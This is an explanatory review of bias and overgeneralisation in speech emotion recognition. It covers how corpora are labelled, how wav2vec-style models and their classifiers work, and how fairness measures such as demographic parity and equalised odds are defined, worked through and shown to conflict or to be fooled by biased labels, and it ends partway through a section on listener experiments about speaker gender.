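# Bias and overgeneralisation in speech emotion recognition across speakers, accents and dialogue

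## How machines are trained to recognise emotion in speech

Speech emotion recognition (SER) software assigns an emotion to a recording of a voice. Its output may be a word, such as "anger", or a score for how calm or agitated the speaker sounds. Proposed uses include mental health care, security, education and any device that people talk to. An SER system learns from a corpus, a collection of recordings with emotion labels. The labels usually come from raters, who listen to each clip and judge what emotion it conveys. The system learns to reproduce the emotion that raters reported hearing or, in some corpora, that an actor set out to perform, and nobody measures what the speaker felt.

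Speech conveys emotion through both the words and the way the speaker says them. According to Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, words are the better guide to whether someone is in a pleasant or unpleasant state, while tone of voice is the better guide to how agitated or forceful they are. Anger usually makes speech louder, higher in pitch and faster, while sadness makes it quieter, lower and slower. *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking* (2026) lists these tendencies but notes that angry speech is sometimes slow and drawn out. A system trained only on shouted anger therefore learns a rule that doesn't cover every form of anger.

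### From a recording to a label

In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a collection of speech labelled for emotion. They cut podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge and short enough that the emotion probably holds steady. At least five raters hear each turn. Each rater picks one primary emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or types in another word, and then ticks any secondary emotions. The rater also scores the turn from 1 to 7 on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to in control).

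If three raters choose anger for the landlord clip, one chooses contempt and one chooses neutral, the plurality rule labels the clip only as "anger". If no emotion leads, the clip is labelled "no agreement", as happened with 48,180 of the corpus's 267,905 turns.

The single label discards two of the five raters' votes. *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps them by using a soft label, which records each emotion's share of the vote, here 0.6 for anger, 0.2 for contempt and 0.2 for neutral. It then smooths the shares by spreading 5% of the total evenly over all the emotions, so that none is exactly zero. With eight emotions, the landlord clip's label becomes about 0.576 for anger, 0.196 each for contempt and neutral, and 0.006 for each of the other five. For the scales, the label is the raters' average, so arousal scores of 5, 6, 6, 4 and 5 give 5.2.

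Emotion categories and scales overlap, but one cannot be converted exactly into the other. In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) compared earlier studies to work out where each category should fall on the scales. They placed anger at low valence, high arousal and high dominance. Fear differs from anger only in having low dominance, and sadness is low on all three. However, Busso and colleagues found that clips in the same category vary widely on the scales, as might be expected given that anger, for example, can be hot or cold.

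The choice of raters matters because their consensus is treated as the correct label. In MSP-Podcast, 75 students at one Texas university supplied about two thirds of the 1.4 million annotations, after bots and careless workers had spoilt the earlier crowdsourcing. Each week the students saw how they ranked on agreement with other raters, and those who fell below a threshold had to retrain. This makes the labels more consistent, but it cannot catch a mistake that most of the raters share, such as a stereotype about how a group of people sounds.

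### From a label to a prediction

Older SER systems used features that engineers chose by hand. In the classical method, summarised in *EmotionAI* (2026), a program computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the spectrum of each short slice of sound, and passes them to a shallow classifier. Much recent research starts instead from a self-supervised speech model, a large network trained on unlabelled speech. Common choices include wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R.

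Wagner and colleagues describe how wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT work. Both take in speech as a raw waveform. Convolutional layers convert it into a sequence of vectors, one for about every 20 milliseconds, and transformer layers then adjust each vector based on the others. In pre-training, developers mask some of the time steps and train the network to fill the gaps. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the missing piece from a set that also contains wrong ones, while HuBERT learns to predict which cluster of similar sounds the missing piece belongs to. Pre-training uses no emotion labels, but the choice of speech may still affect the model. Some of the models in the comparison were trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, and XLS-R was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages.

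A small classifier then predicts an emotion from these vectors. In the simplest version, it averages them into a single vector for the whole clip, then applies one hidden layer and one output layer. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the raters' label and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Developers may train only the classifier, or they may also adjust the transformer layers underneath, which is called fine-tuning.

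A category system outputs a probability for each emotion. Many report only the highest. Lin and colleagues count every emotion whose probability exceeds 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of emotions on offer. With eight emotions the bar is 0.125, so an ideal system would return anger, contempt and neutral together for the landlord clip. A system built for the scales outputs three numbers instead. Researchers usually train and grade it with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which compares predictions *ŷ* with labels *y*:

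CCC = 2ρσ<sub>y</sub>σ<sub>ŷ</sub> / (σ<sub>y</sub>² + σ<sub>ŷ</sub>² + (μ<sub>y</sub> − μ<sub>ŷ</sub>)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, the σs are standard deviations and the μs are means. The coefficient reaches 1 only if the predictions rise and fall with the labels and have the same mean and spread. A system that follows every change in arousal but always predicts one point too high scores below 1.

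Busso and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM on their own corpus and report a macro-F1 of 0.297 on the main test set. F1 combines precision (the share of clips the system labels "anger" that carry that label in the corpus) with recall (the share of angry clips the system finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 across the emotions, counting each equally. This makes it a demanding measure here, because the corpus holds 79,117 neutral turns and only 1,943 fearful ones. On a test set with 400 turns per emotion, the score was 0.356. The model did better on the scales, with a CCC of about 0.72 for valence and arousal and 0.65 for dominance on the main test set. Error is therefore already high before any comparison between groups of speakers.

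Most podcast speech is neutral, so Busso and colleagues had used existing emotion models to find clips for the raters that were likely to be emotional. Some early users of the corpus objected that this might bias the selection, and the team responded with a test set of clips chosen without those models. WavLM's macro-F1 falls to 0.206 on this set. The labels may explain part of the drop, since the raters also agreed less about these clips.

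A network pre-trained on speech sounds also learns a good deal about words, which matters for bias. Wagner and colleagues traced their models' success on valence to this implicit knowledge of language, so a system that is never given a transcript can still depend on what the speaker said.

Audio language models are large language models that accept sound as input and answer in text. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark built around two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, lists the permitted emotions in the written prompt. A user can therefore switch from four emotions to eight without retraining the model, whereas a conventional classifier has its categories built into its output layer. The training data released for at least one audio language model includes IEMOCAP and MELD, two corpora that researchers also use as tests, so a good score on them may partly reflect earlier exposure. *EmotionAI*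 notes that these models also combine the emotion classifier and the text generator in one network, so researchers cannot replace one of them to see which caused a result. Its own design keeps a separate classifier and passes the emotion scores to a text-only language model.

### The corpora and the people in them

For decades, most emotional speech corpora came from actors. An actor can say the same sentence in seven emotions in a quiet room, which allows clean comparisons. But Busso and colleagues point out that actors given set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotypical emotion, and a model trained on them may learn the exaggeration. Natural recordings avoid this problem, but they represent emotions unevenly. Speech from a television programme about relationship trouble tends to be negative, for example, while casual conversation tends to be positive.

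A clip of acted speech can also have two different correct labels. *VoxEmo* separates expressed labels (the emotion the actor was aiming for) from perceived labels (the emotion raters heard). For the CREMA-D corpus, it uses expressed labels, while Derington and colleagues use listeners' ratings of the audio and drop clips on which the listeners reached no agreement. Two studies of CREMA-D can therefore score the same prediction differently.

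The table combines descriptions from Derington and colleagues with speaker counts from Busso and colleagues.

| Corpus | Language | Source of the speech | Speakers | What the descriptions give about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB | German | Actors speaking ten set sentences | 10 | 5 women, 5 men |
| IEMOCAP | English | Pairs of actors in scripted and improvised dialogue | 10 | 5 women, 5 men |
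| RAVDESS | English | Professional actors speaking two set statements | 24 | 12 women, 12 men |
| CREMA-D | English | Actors speaking twelve set sentences | 91 | 48 women, 43 men; ages 20 to 74; race and ethnicity |
| MELD | English | Scenes from the television series *Friends* | 407 | No breakdown |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | English | Podcasts | 3,641 | Gender, and an identity number for most clips |

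A network trained on ten speakers can hardly separate what anger sounds like from what those ten people sound like when angry. MELD has 407 speakers, but the six leads of the series have most of the lines. MSP-Podcast grew from 1,433 speakers in version 1.10, which many of the published bias studies use, to 3,641 speakers and 409 hours of speech in version 2.0, the final release. But many of these speakers contribute little speech. Chou, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, kept only 515 of the speakers in version 1.10 because they wanted at least 32 clips per person. In version 2.0, only 1,015 speakers contribute five minutes or more.

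Of the six corpora, only CREMA-D's description covers age, race and ethnicity, so it is the natural place to look for differences between those groups, although its speakers are acting. For MSP-Podcast, Busso and colleagues sought diverse speakers but report only their gender and identity. (Their text counts 2,043 women and 1,598 men, but their table reverses the figures.) They also release the age and gender of the raters. Neither paper's account of the six corpora mentions an accent label. Wagner and colleagues tested group fairness only for gender because they lacked the information or the data sets to test anything else.

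### What "emotional overgeneralisation" means

Training on small corpora, set sentences and a narrow range of voices can lead a system to apply a link it has learnt between a cue and an emotion where that link does not hold. This mistake can be called emotional overgeneralisation. The cue can be in the voice, the words or the earlier dialogue. For example, suppose a system is trained on actors who raised their voices to express anger, and its user talks loudly because of poor hearing. If the system repeatedly labels the user's remarks about the weather as angry, it is overgeneralising from loudness.

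The term is not standard in SER research. Derington and colleagues write about shortcuts and spurious correlations, and other researchers refer simply to poor generalisation. These phrases largely overlap in meaning, but they are easy to confuse with some related ideas.

Random error has no consistent cue behind it. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) describes a clip that six raters unanimously heard as fearful but Google's Gemini 3 labelled happy. The cause of that mistake is unknown. It counts as random error until other clips that share a feature with it are mislabelled in the same direction.

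A speech emotion recognition system has uneven accuracy when it is right more often for some groups of speakers than for others, whatever the reason. Lin and colleagues found that systems trained on a corpus of Mandarin podcasts had an F1 score for neutral speech about 25 points higher for men than for women, and a score for happy speech about 29 points lower. Overgeneralisation could produce such gaps, but so could noisier recordings of one group or less consistent labelling of their speech.

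A stereotyped label is a wrong label that matches a common belief about the speaker's group, such as "anger" for a calm Black speaker. A table of accuracy by group will not reveal this kind of error, because it doesn't show which wrong labels the system gave. The error may come from overgeneralisation, if the system has linked anger to a vocal feature that is more common in that group. But if the raters who labelled the data heard anger in those voices, the system has learnt their labels correctly, and repeating the stereotype will improve its test score.

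Psychologists have used a very similar term, "emotion overgeneralization", since Leslie Zebrowitz introduced it in 1996. It describes how people judge someone's character from a permanent facial structure that resembles an expression. For example, people with a low brow look a little angry at rest, so strangers take them to be domineering. Seeing a real scowl and concluding that the scowler is always like that is a different error, called temporal extension.

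One study in this tradition resembles an SER experiment, though it used faces. In *Facial Resemblance to Emotions*, Zebrowitz, Kikuchi and Fellous (2010) trained small neural networks to tell angry, happy or surprised faces from neutral ones, using 18 facial measurements from photographs of 52 White men and women. They then tested the networks on 312 neutral faces of White, Black and Korean people. The anger unit responded more to men than to women, and more to White faces than to Black or Korean ones. Black faces activated the happy and surprise units more than White faces did. So when a classifier trained on one group's expressions was given other groups' neutral faces, its outputs indicated emotion, though the pattern was contrary to the stereotype of the angry Black man. The anger result needs some caution because that network classified only 68% of new test faces correctly, against about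 87% for happiness and surprise.

In a second experiment, the team found that such resemblance shapes people's impressions of character even after allowing for attractiveness and babyish features. *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces* reports that neutral faces that people find threatening tend to resemble angry ones. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a comparison of many facial characteristics, in which resemblance to an expression influenced first impressions most.

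The extension of emotion overgeneralisation from faces to voices is still tentative. Chappuis and Grandjean (2022), in *Set the tone*, list it among the theories about faces, but they apply only the babyface version to voices, in which listeners judge childlike voices to be weaker, less competent and warmer. Pinheiro (2025), in *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, goes further and suggests that a low pitch may call up the category "male", which calls up "aggressive", which makes a listener more likely to hear an ambiguous remark as angry. Men's voices average about 120 hertz and women's about 220. This is a proposal for research, and some of its support comes from studies of faces. It describes an inference from a lasting feature of the speaker to a passing emotion, which is a slightly different direction from Zebrowitz's idea and the one that matters for SER. Pinheiro also argues that "angry"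 and "aggressive" may be inseparable in a first impression of a stranger.

People and machines could also err in opposite directions when judging pitch. Anger usually raises a speaker's pitch, so a system that has learnt from a few speakers to associate high pitch with anger would detect too much anger in naturally high voices. Human listeners seem to make the opposite error. In the experiments reported in *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* (2023), they judged voices that sounded low-pitched to be more threatening, specifically when the speaker was male. Threat is not quite the same as anger, but raters who confuse the two will label speech incorrectly, and a system trained on those labels could make either error.

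## What counts as bias and how it is calculated

A system that mislabels calm remarks as angry is biased only if it does so more often for some speakers than for others. Researchers measure this difference in several incompatible ways. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 400 studies and sets out seven definitions of fairness for speech software. The least demanding, fairness through unawareness, requires only that developers don't tell the system which group a speaker belongs to. This achieves little for speech, because accent, rhythm and voice quality often reveal the group anyway. Most of the other definitions compare the system's output for different speakers.

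### One classifier, two groups

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 clips of women, 300 of them angry, and 1,000 clips of men, 100 of them angry, so the base rates of anger are 30% and 10%. Assume for now that the labels are correct. In both groups, a classifier flags 80% of the angry clips as angry and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Angry clips | 300 | 100 |
| Angry clips flagged | 240 | 80 |
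| Other clips flagged | 70 | 90 |
| All clips flagged | 310 (31%) | 170 (17%) |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% |
| Precision | 77% | 47% |

In the formulas below, Y is a clip's label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, G is the speaker's group, and a and b are any two groups. Y and Ŷ are 1 for "angry" and 0 for anything else. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a's clips that the classifier flags as angry.

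Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that share to be the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The classifier fails, with 31% for women and 17% for men.

Equal opportunity looks only at the angry clips. It requires equal recall, also known as the true-positive rate (TPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates (FPR), the share of other clips that the classifier flags:

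P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The classifier meets both criteria, with rates of 80% and 10% in each group.

Overall accuracy equality requires the classifier to be right equally often:

P(Ŷ = Y | G = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = b)

The classifier narrowly fails the test of equal accuracy, with 87% for women and 89% for men. The gap arises because it is more accurate on clips that are not angry, and more of the men's clips are not angry. It is no worse at recognising anger or calm in women than in men. Equal accuracy can also hide a serious difference. If a system was tested on 1,000 clips of women and 1,000 of men, and its only errors were missing 100 angry clips of women and wrongly flagging 100 calm clips of men as angry, it would be 90% accurate for both.

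Predictive parity requires equal precision, so that a flag is equally reliable whoever the speaker is:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Here a flag is right 77% of the time for women and 47% for men, so a call-centre manager who acts on the flags would be wrong about most of the men flagged.

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) recount a well-known dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates.

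### Why demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds

Write p for a group's base rate and q for the share of its clips that the classifier flags. Every flagged clip is either an angry clip or a false alarm, so

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same for women (w) and men (m). Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q<sub>w</sub> − q<sub>m</sub> = (p<sub>w</sub> − p<sub>m</sub>) × (TPR − FPR)

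In the example, the product is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the 14-point gap between 31% and 17%. Demographic parity requires the product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier flags calm clips at the same rate as angry ones, and its output carries no information about anger. An informative classifier therefore cannot meet both criteria when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this result the same way.

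A developer could still force parity by flagging more men. To flag 310 of the men's clips while catching 80 of the angry ones, the classifier would have to flag 230 calm clips instead of 90. Equal opportunity would still hold, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) confirms that relaxing equalised odds to equal opportunity removes the conflict with parity. But more calm men would be wrongly flagged, raising the false-positive rate for men to 26%, against 10% for women.

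The proof covers yes-or-no decisions. Grazioso and colleagues show that with three or more emotions, parity and equalised odds can both hold under strict conditions. For example, suppose 10% of women's clips are angry and 20% fearful, 20% of men's are angry and 10% fearful, and the rest are neutral. A classifier that separates anger and fear from neutral can satisfy both criteria, but only because it treats anger and fear identically and so ignores the one difference between the groups.

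Whether a parity gap is evidence of bias depends on the recordings. Women and men on podcasts may talk about different things in different moods, so a gap between the emotions predicted for them may be accurate. Derington and colleagues apply demographic parity to recordings in which speakers with 31 accents all read the same English paragraph. There is little reason to expect readers with one accent to be angrier than the rest, so a large gap would be suspicious. Parity is also convenient for these recordings because it can be calculated without emotion labels.

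Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, had to choose between the criteria in 2019. They rejected demographic parity because, in the standard example of bank loans, it can force a lender to approve unsuitable applicants. They chose equalised odds, divided arousal into low and high, and added up the differences in recall (r) between female (f) and male (m) speakers:

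TPR<sub>diff</sub> = (r<sub>low,f</sub> − r<sub>low,m</sub>) + (r<sub>high,f</sub> − r<sub>high,m</sub>)

The differences are added with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. A system that scored all women as calmer than they sounded would detect less of their agitated speech and more of their calm speech. If the differences were 10 points in each direction, the total would be zero.

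### When the labels themselves are biased

All of these criteria except demographic parity treat the label as the truth. Suppose the raters label the women's clips correctly but label 90 calm clips of men as angry, along with the 100 that really are angry. The men's clips then have 190 "angry" labels.

Suppose raters label one calm man in ten as angry but never do this to a calm woman. A model that reproduces their labels exactly will make the same errors. Measured against those labels, however, it has a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 0% and an accuracy of 100% for both women and men, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds, overall accuracy equality and predictive parity.

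A model that judged every clip correctly would score worse on equalised odds than one that repeated the raters' mistake. It would find only 100 of the men's 190 clips labelled "angry", a recall of 53%, against 100% for women. A developer who selected models by equalised odds would therefore reject it and keep the biased one. Selecting by demographic parity would lead to the same choice, because the correct model flags 30% of women's clips and 10% of men's, a gap of 20 percentage points, while the biased one flags 30% and 19%, a gap of 11.

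The criterion that fails here is measurement invariance, which means that a label has the same meaning in every group. If C is the emotion that the speaker expressed and L is the label that the clip received, it requires

P(L | C, G = a) = P(L | C, G = b)

In the example, a calm clip has a 10% chance of being labelled "angry" if the speaker is a man and no chance if the speaker is a woman. But a researcher who has only the labels cannot calculate these probabilities, because C is missing. In an acted corpus, the expressed label can be used in place of C, although some actors may be less convincing than others.

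Researchers know that emotion labels can be biased but don't always test for it. Bargh and colleagues distinguish outcomes that anyone can check, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, from past human decisions, such as hiring, and advise caution with error-based measures when the labels come from human decisions. Emotion labels are also human judgements. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that a system may appear to satisfy equalised odds even though its annotations are unfair. Gorrostieta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether their raters had introduced bias.

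### Comparing individuals instead of groups

Individual fairness requires similar speakers or utterances to receive similar results, whatever group they belong to. One way to write this is to limit how fast the output of a model M can change between any two clips x and x′:

|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ K × d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the clips are and K is a constant. Some SER studies use a consistency score instead, which compares each prediction ŷ<sub>i</sub> with the average prediction for the k most similar clips:

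Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |ŷ<sub>i</sub> − (1/k) Σ<sub>j∈N(i)</sub> ŷ<sub>j</sub>|

N(i) is the set of clips most similar to clip i, n is the total number of clips and 1 is a perfect score.

Individual fairness scores depend on how "similar" is defined, and Grazioso and colleagues stress that this definition has to come from outside the formula. SER researchers often take it from a neural network's internal representation. If that network places one group's calm speech near other people's angry speech, a classifier can label all of it angry and still score well on individual fairness. Individual and group fairness can also conflict. The survey by Lin and colleagues reports that training an SER system for parity between groups can make its treatment of similar clips less consistent.

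Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same speaker would have received the same result as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ<sub>G←a</sub> = k | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>G←b</sub> = k | X = x, G = a)

X is the recording, k is any emotion, and Ŷ<sub>G←b</sub> is the prediction the system would have made if the speaker had belonged to group b. Nobody can test this counterfactual directly, because doing so requires a causal model of how belonging to a group shapes a voice, and no such model exists. Researchers use voice conversion as a substitute, but the system may then be reacting to conversion artefacts.

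### More emotions and more groups

SER systems usually choose among several emotions, and attributes such as age and accent have more than two groups. D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition*, use a common solution called one-against-rest. They take one emotion at a time and treat all the others as "not this emotion". For each emotion c, they calculate the gap U<sub>c</sub> between every pair of groups and average over the pairs. They then average over the emotions:

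U<sub>c</sub> = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ<sub>i<j</sub> U<sub>c</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)

U = (1/K) × Σ<sub>c</sub> U<sub>c</sub>

Here m is the number of groups and K is now the number of emotions.

Averaging across emotions makes large gaps look small. Suppose a system with eight emotions moves 20% of one group's clips from "neutral" to "anger" and classifies everyone else's clips correctly. The parity gap is 20 points for each of these two emotions and zero for the other six, so the average is 5 points. The average can never exceed 2/K, where K is the number of emotions. This limit is 25 points with eight emotions and 50 with four, so scores from corpora with different numbers of emotions are not directly comparable.

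D'Asaro and colleagues report gaps between women and men in RAVDESS of 2.30 points for demographic parity, 12.39 for equal opportunity and 46.58 for overall accuracy equality, and conclude that Qwen2-Audio's unfairness lies mainly in its accuracy. However, every RAVDESS actor performs the same set of emotions, so each group's accuracy is close to a plain average of its recall for the eight emotions. If recall differs by about 12 points on average, accuracy cannot differ by 47. The formula may explain the discrepancy. The team took its measures from Purificato and colleagues, whose version of overall accuracy equality, according to Grazioso and colleagues, adds up the precision for each emotion. Such a sum could produce a gap of 47 even if the gap for each emotion were small.

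One-against-rest also merges all the wrong answers, which is a serious drawback when looking for stereotyped labels. A system might mislabel 20% of calm men as angry and 20% of calm women as sad. Its recall for calm speech would be the same for both. To find the difference, a researcher needs the full version of equalised odds, which compares every combination of true label and predicted label:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = b), for all emotions j and k

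Grazioso and colleagues recommend this version and report the largest gap rather than the average, which can hide a bad result among good ones. However, this version leaves fewer clips in each cell. With eight emotions, each group has 64 combinations, and the largest of 64 gaps may be due to chance.

Derington and colleagues instead compare recall and precision for each emotion. Precision depends on base rates, so the classifier in the example above would fail their test even though it satisfies equalised odds. To reduce this problem, they balance the test sets where the groups' labels differ greatly, by selecting 1,000 clips from the smallest group and then 1,000 with similar labels from each of the others.

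Even for one emotion, there are many ways to summarise the differences between several groups. If a system finds 80% of the anger in three accents and 60% in a fourth, the largest gap is 20 points, the average gap between pairs of accents is 10, the standard deviation is about 8.7, and the mean distance from the average is 7.5. Published studies use all of these, so a reported "gap" means little unless the reader knows which measure it is.

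Groups can also overlap, so a system can treat women and men equally, and Black and white speakers equally, while treating Black women badly. Grazioso and colleagues therefore treat each combination of attributes as a separate group, but the number of groups grows quickly and many contain too few people to measure.

### How large a gap has to be

A system that ignores the speaker will still show some difference between groups by chance. Derington and colleagues use simulations to estimate how large that difference can be. Their simulated model gives each clip one of four emotions at random. They calculate the difference for a given number of groups and clips, repeat this 1,000 times, and base the pass mark on the largest difference. For arousal, valence and dominance, they instead draw random scores from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1. With three groups and at least 600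 clips in each, the largest chance difference in the mean score is below 0.025, so 0.025 can serve as the pass mark.

Small groups need much looser pass limits. For the accent test, the team simulated 30 groups of 60 clips each and set a limit of 22.5 percentage points for each emotion. The language test has 2,000 clips in each of six languages, and its limit is 10 points, including a small increase to allow for differences in content.

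The reason is the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of clips. If the true proportion is 25%, the standard error is 5.6 points with 60 clips and 1.0 point with 2,000. Halving it takes four times as many clips. The accent limit is about four standard errors, which makes false alarms rare but lets large gaps pass. A system that labelled 25% of all clips angry but 47% of the clips in one accent would still pass.

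The simulation also treats every clip as independent, but the accent recordings come from only ten speakers per accent. Sixty clips from ten people contain less information about an accent than sixty clips from sixty people, because one habitually loud speaker affects several clips. A failed test may therefore reflect a few individuals rather than the accent. In their survey, Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole speakers instead of single clips when calculating the margin of error. For studies that compare many groups, they describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study reports.

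A poor system can easily pass fairness tests that use random models as the standard. Of the eleven models that Derington and colleagues tested, axlstm passed the most tests, at 98%, but it also tied for the lowest average performance, and its valence predictions had a CCC of just 0.14. Derington and colleagues treat a failed test as a sign that a model is probably unfair to a group, but they do not treat a pass as proof of fairness.

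### Relating several attributes to error at once

Most fairness measures examine one attribute at a time. If older speakers in a corpus are mostly men, a gap between age groups may reflect sex rather than age. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) try to separate such effects in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* with Weighted Attribute Fairness (WAF), a method in which a second model learns to predict the first model's errors.

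They begin by calculating an error for each clip and each emotion:

e = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 if the clip carries that emotion's label and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the SER system gave to the emotion. The error is large when the system gives a low probability to the right emotion or a high probability to a wrong one. The second model predicts the errors from the speaker's sex, age, race and ethnicity, and from 100 numbers taken from the SER system's internal representation of the clip. Each attribute is 1 for the group the team calls privileged (men, people aged 20 to 35, Caucasians and non-Hispanics) and −1 for everyone else. The weight the model learns for an attribute is its WAF score. A positive score means more error for the privileged group, a negative score means more error for everyone else, and zero means no effect.

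To test the method, the team created artificial predictions with known biases. For example, they increased the error on happiness for speakers aged 20 to 35 and on anger for male speakers in that age range, and added no bias for fear. They then used mutual information to measure how strongly each attribute was related to each emotion's error, and checked which fairness measure tracked it best. WAF had a correlation of 0.82 with mutual information. The absolute correlation was 0.79 for the false-positive rate, 0.63 for statistical parity and 0.59 for equal opportunity. WAF's lead over the false-positive rate is small, and it disappears with rank correlation (0.60 against 0.61).

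The method also handles combinations of attributes less well than its purpose suggests. In Ogunnubi and colleagues' illustration of the anger bias, the error is 0.9 for young men and 0.1 for everyone else. A model that adds one weight for sex and one for age cannot reproduce this pattern. If the groups were the same size, its best fit would be 0.7 for young men, 0.3 for young women and for older men, and −0.1 for older women. The team estimates each group's total error by adding weights in this way, and its estimates were furthest off, by 0.64, for speakers privileged on all four attributes.

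The team then applied WAF to HuBERT and WavLM models they had fine-tuned on CREMA-D. The scores for sex and race were as follows.

| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Race, HuBERT | Race, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.060 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | −0.023 | −0.041 |
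| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The largest scores were for happiness, where HuBERT and WavLM both made more errors with men. Both systems made more errors with women for anger, disgust, neutral speech and sadness, but the differences were smaller. Scores for age and ethnicity were all below 0.08 in absolute value. The two systems had very similar scores, which suggests that the pattern comes from something they share, such as the corpus.

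The design makes the scores hard to interpret. The team split the clips at random, balancing only the emotions, so the same actors can appear in both the training and the test data. The 100 numbers from the internal representation probably contain information about the speaker's sex, so adjusting for them may hide part of the effect the score is meant to measure. Grazioso and colleagues warn in general about adjusting for variables that stand in for a protected group.

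Ogunnubi and colleagues conclude that race contributes only weakly to bias overall. For anger, however, race has the largest score of the four attributes in both systems, and the error is greater for speakers who are not Caucasian. The error for anger rises both when a system labels a calm speaker angry and when it misses real anger. The WAF score combines these two mistakes, so it does not establish that the systems attribute too much anger to speakers who are not Caucasian. To tell the mistakes apart, the team would need to report each group's false-positive and false-negative rates for anger.

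## Listener experiments and the labels they produce

If raters hear anger in calm men more often than in calm women, a system trained on their labels will probably do the same. To test whether listeners do this, psychologists change the speaker while keeping the words or the acted emotion constant. They have done this less often with voices than with faces, and the results for voices are weaker than the stereotypes suggest.

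### The speaker's gender and race

A 2022 University of Essex press release, *Women seen as happy and men as angry despite real emotions*, publicised three experiments by the psychologist Sebastian Korb and colleagues. The two experiments on faces support the headline, but the one on voices does not. For the voice experiment, reported in *EmoSex*, Korb, Mikus and colleagues recorded one man and one woman saying "A" for half a second, happily and angrily. Software then blended the recordings in 11 steps from happy to angry and 11 from male to female, which made 121 voices. Seventy-two people rated each voice for emotion and sex.

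The sex of the voice had no overall effect on how angry it sounded, but when a voice was hard to place as male or female, listeners heard it as more male the angrier it was. In a direct comparison, the coefficient for emotion's effect on judgements of sex was 6.42, against −0.29 for the effect of sex on judgements of emotion. Emotion labels could pick up a gender stereotype only through the second effect, which the experiment did not find. However, every clip was a blend of happiness and anger, so the experiment could not test whether a calm man sounds angry.

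Lausen and Schacht (2018), in *Gender Differences in the Recognition of Vocal Emotions*, asked 290 German speakers to identify acted emotions from seven options. Half the listeners heard single words, and the rest heard sentences and wordless cries. For nouns with negative meanings, listeners recognised anger 95% of the time from the male actor and 74% from the female actor. For nonsense sentences the gap reversed, with 69% for the male actor and 98% for the female actor. Each of these sets had only one actor of each sex, so the gaps may only reflect how well each actor portrayed anger.

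Two sets had more actors, with ten men and twelve women speaking the name "Anna" in one and five men and five women producing the cries in the other. In both, listeners recognised anger 8 percentage points more often from women than from men, contrary to the idea that anger sounds more natural in a man. They recognised neutral versions of "Anna" equally often from men and women, at 81%, which makes a general habit of hearing emotion in calm men unlikely. The remaining 19% of answers could still have been "angry" for men and "sad" for women, but Lausen and Schacht report only how often listeners were right. They cite an earlier two-emotion experiment by Collignon and colleagues in which listeners leaned towards "disgust" for male actors and "fear" for female actors.

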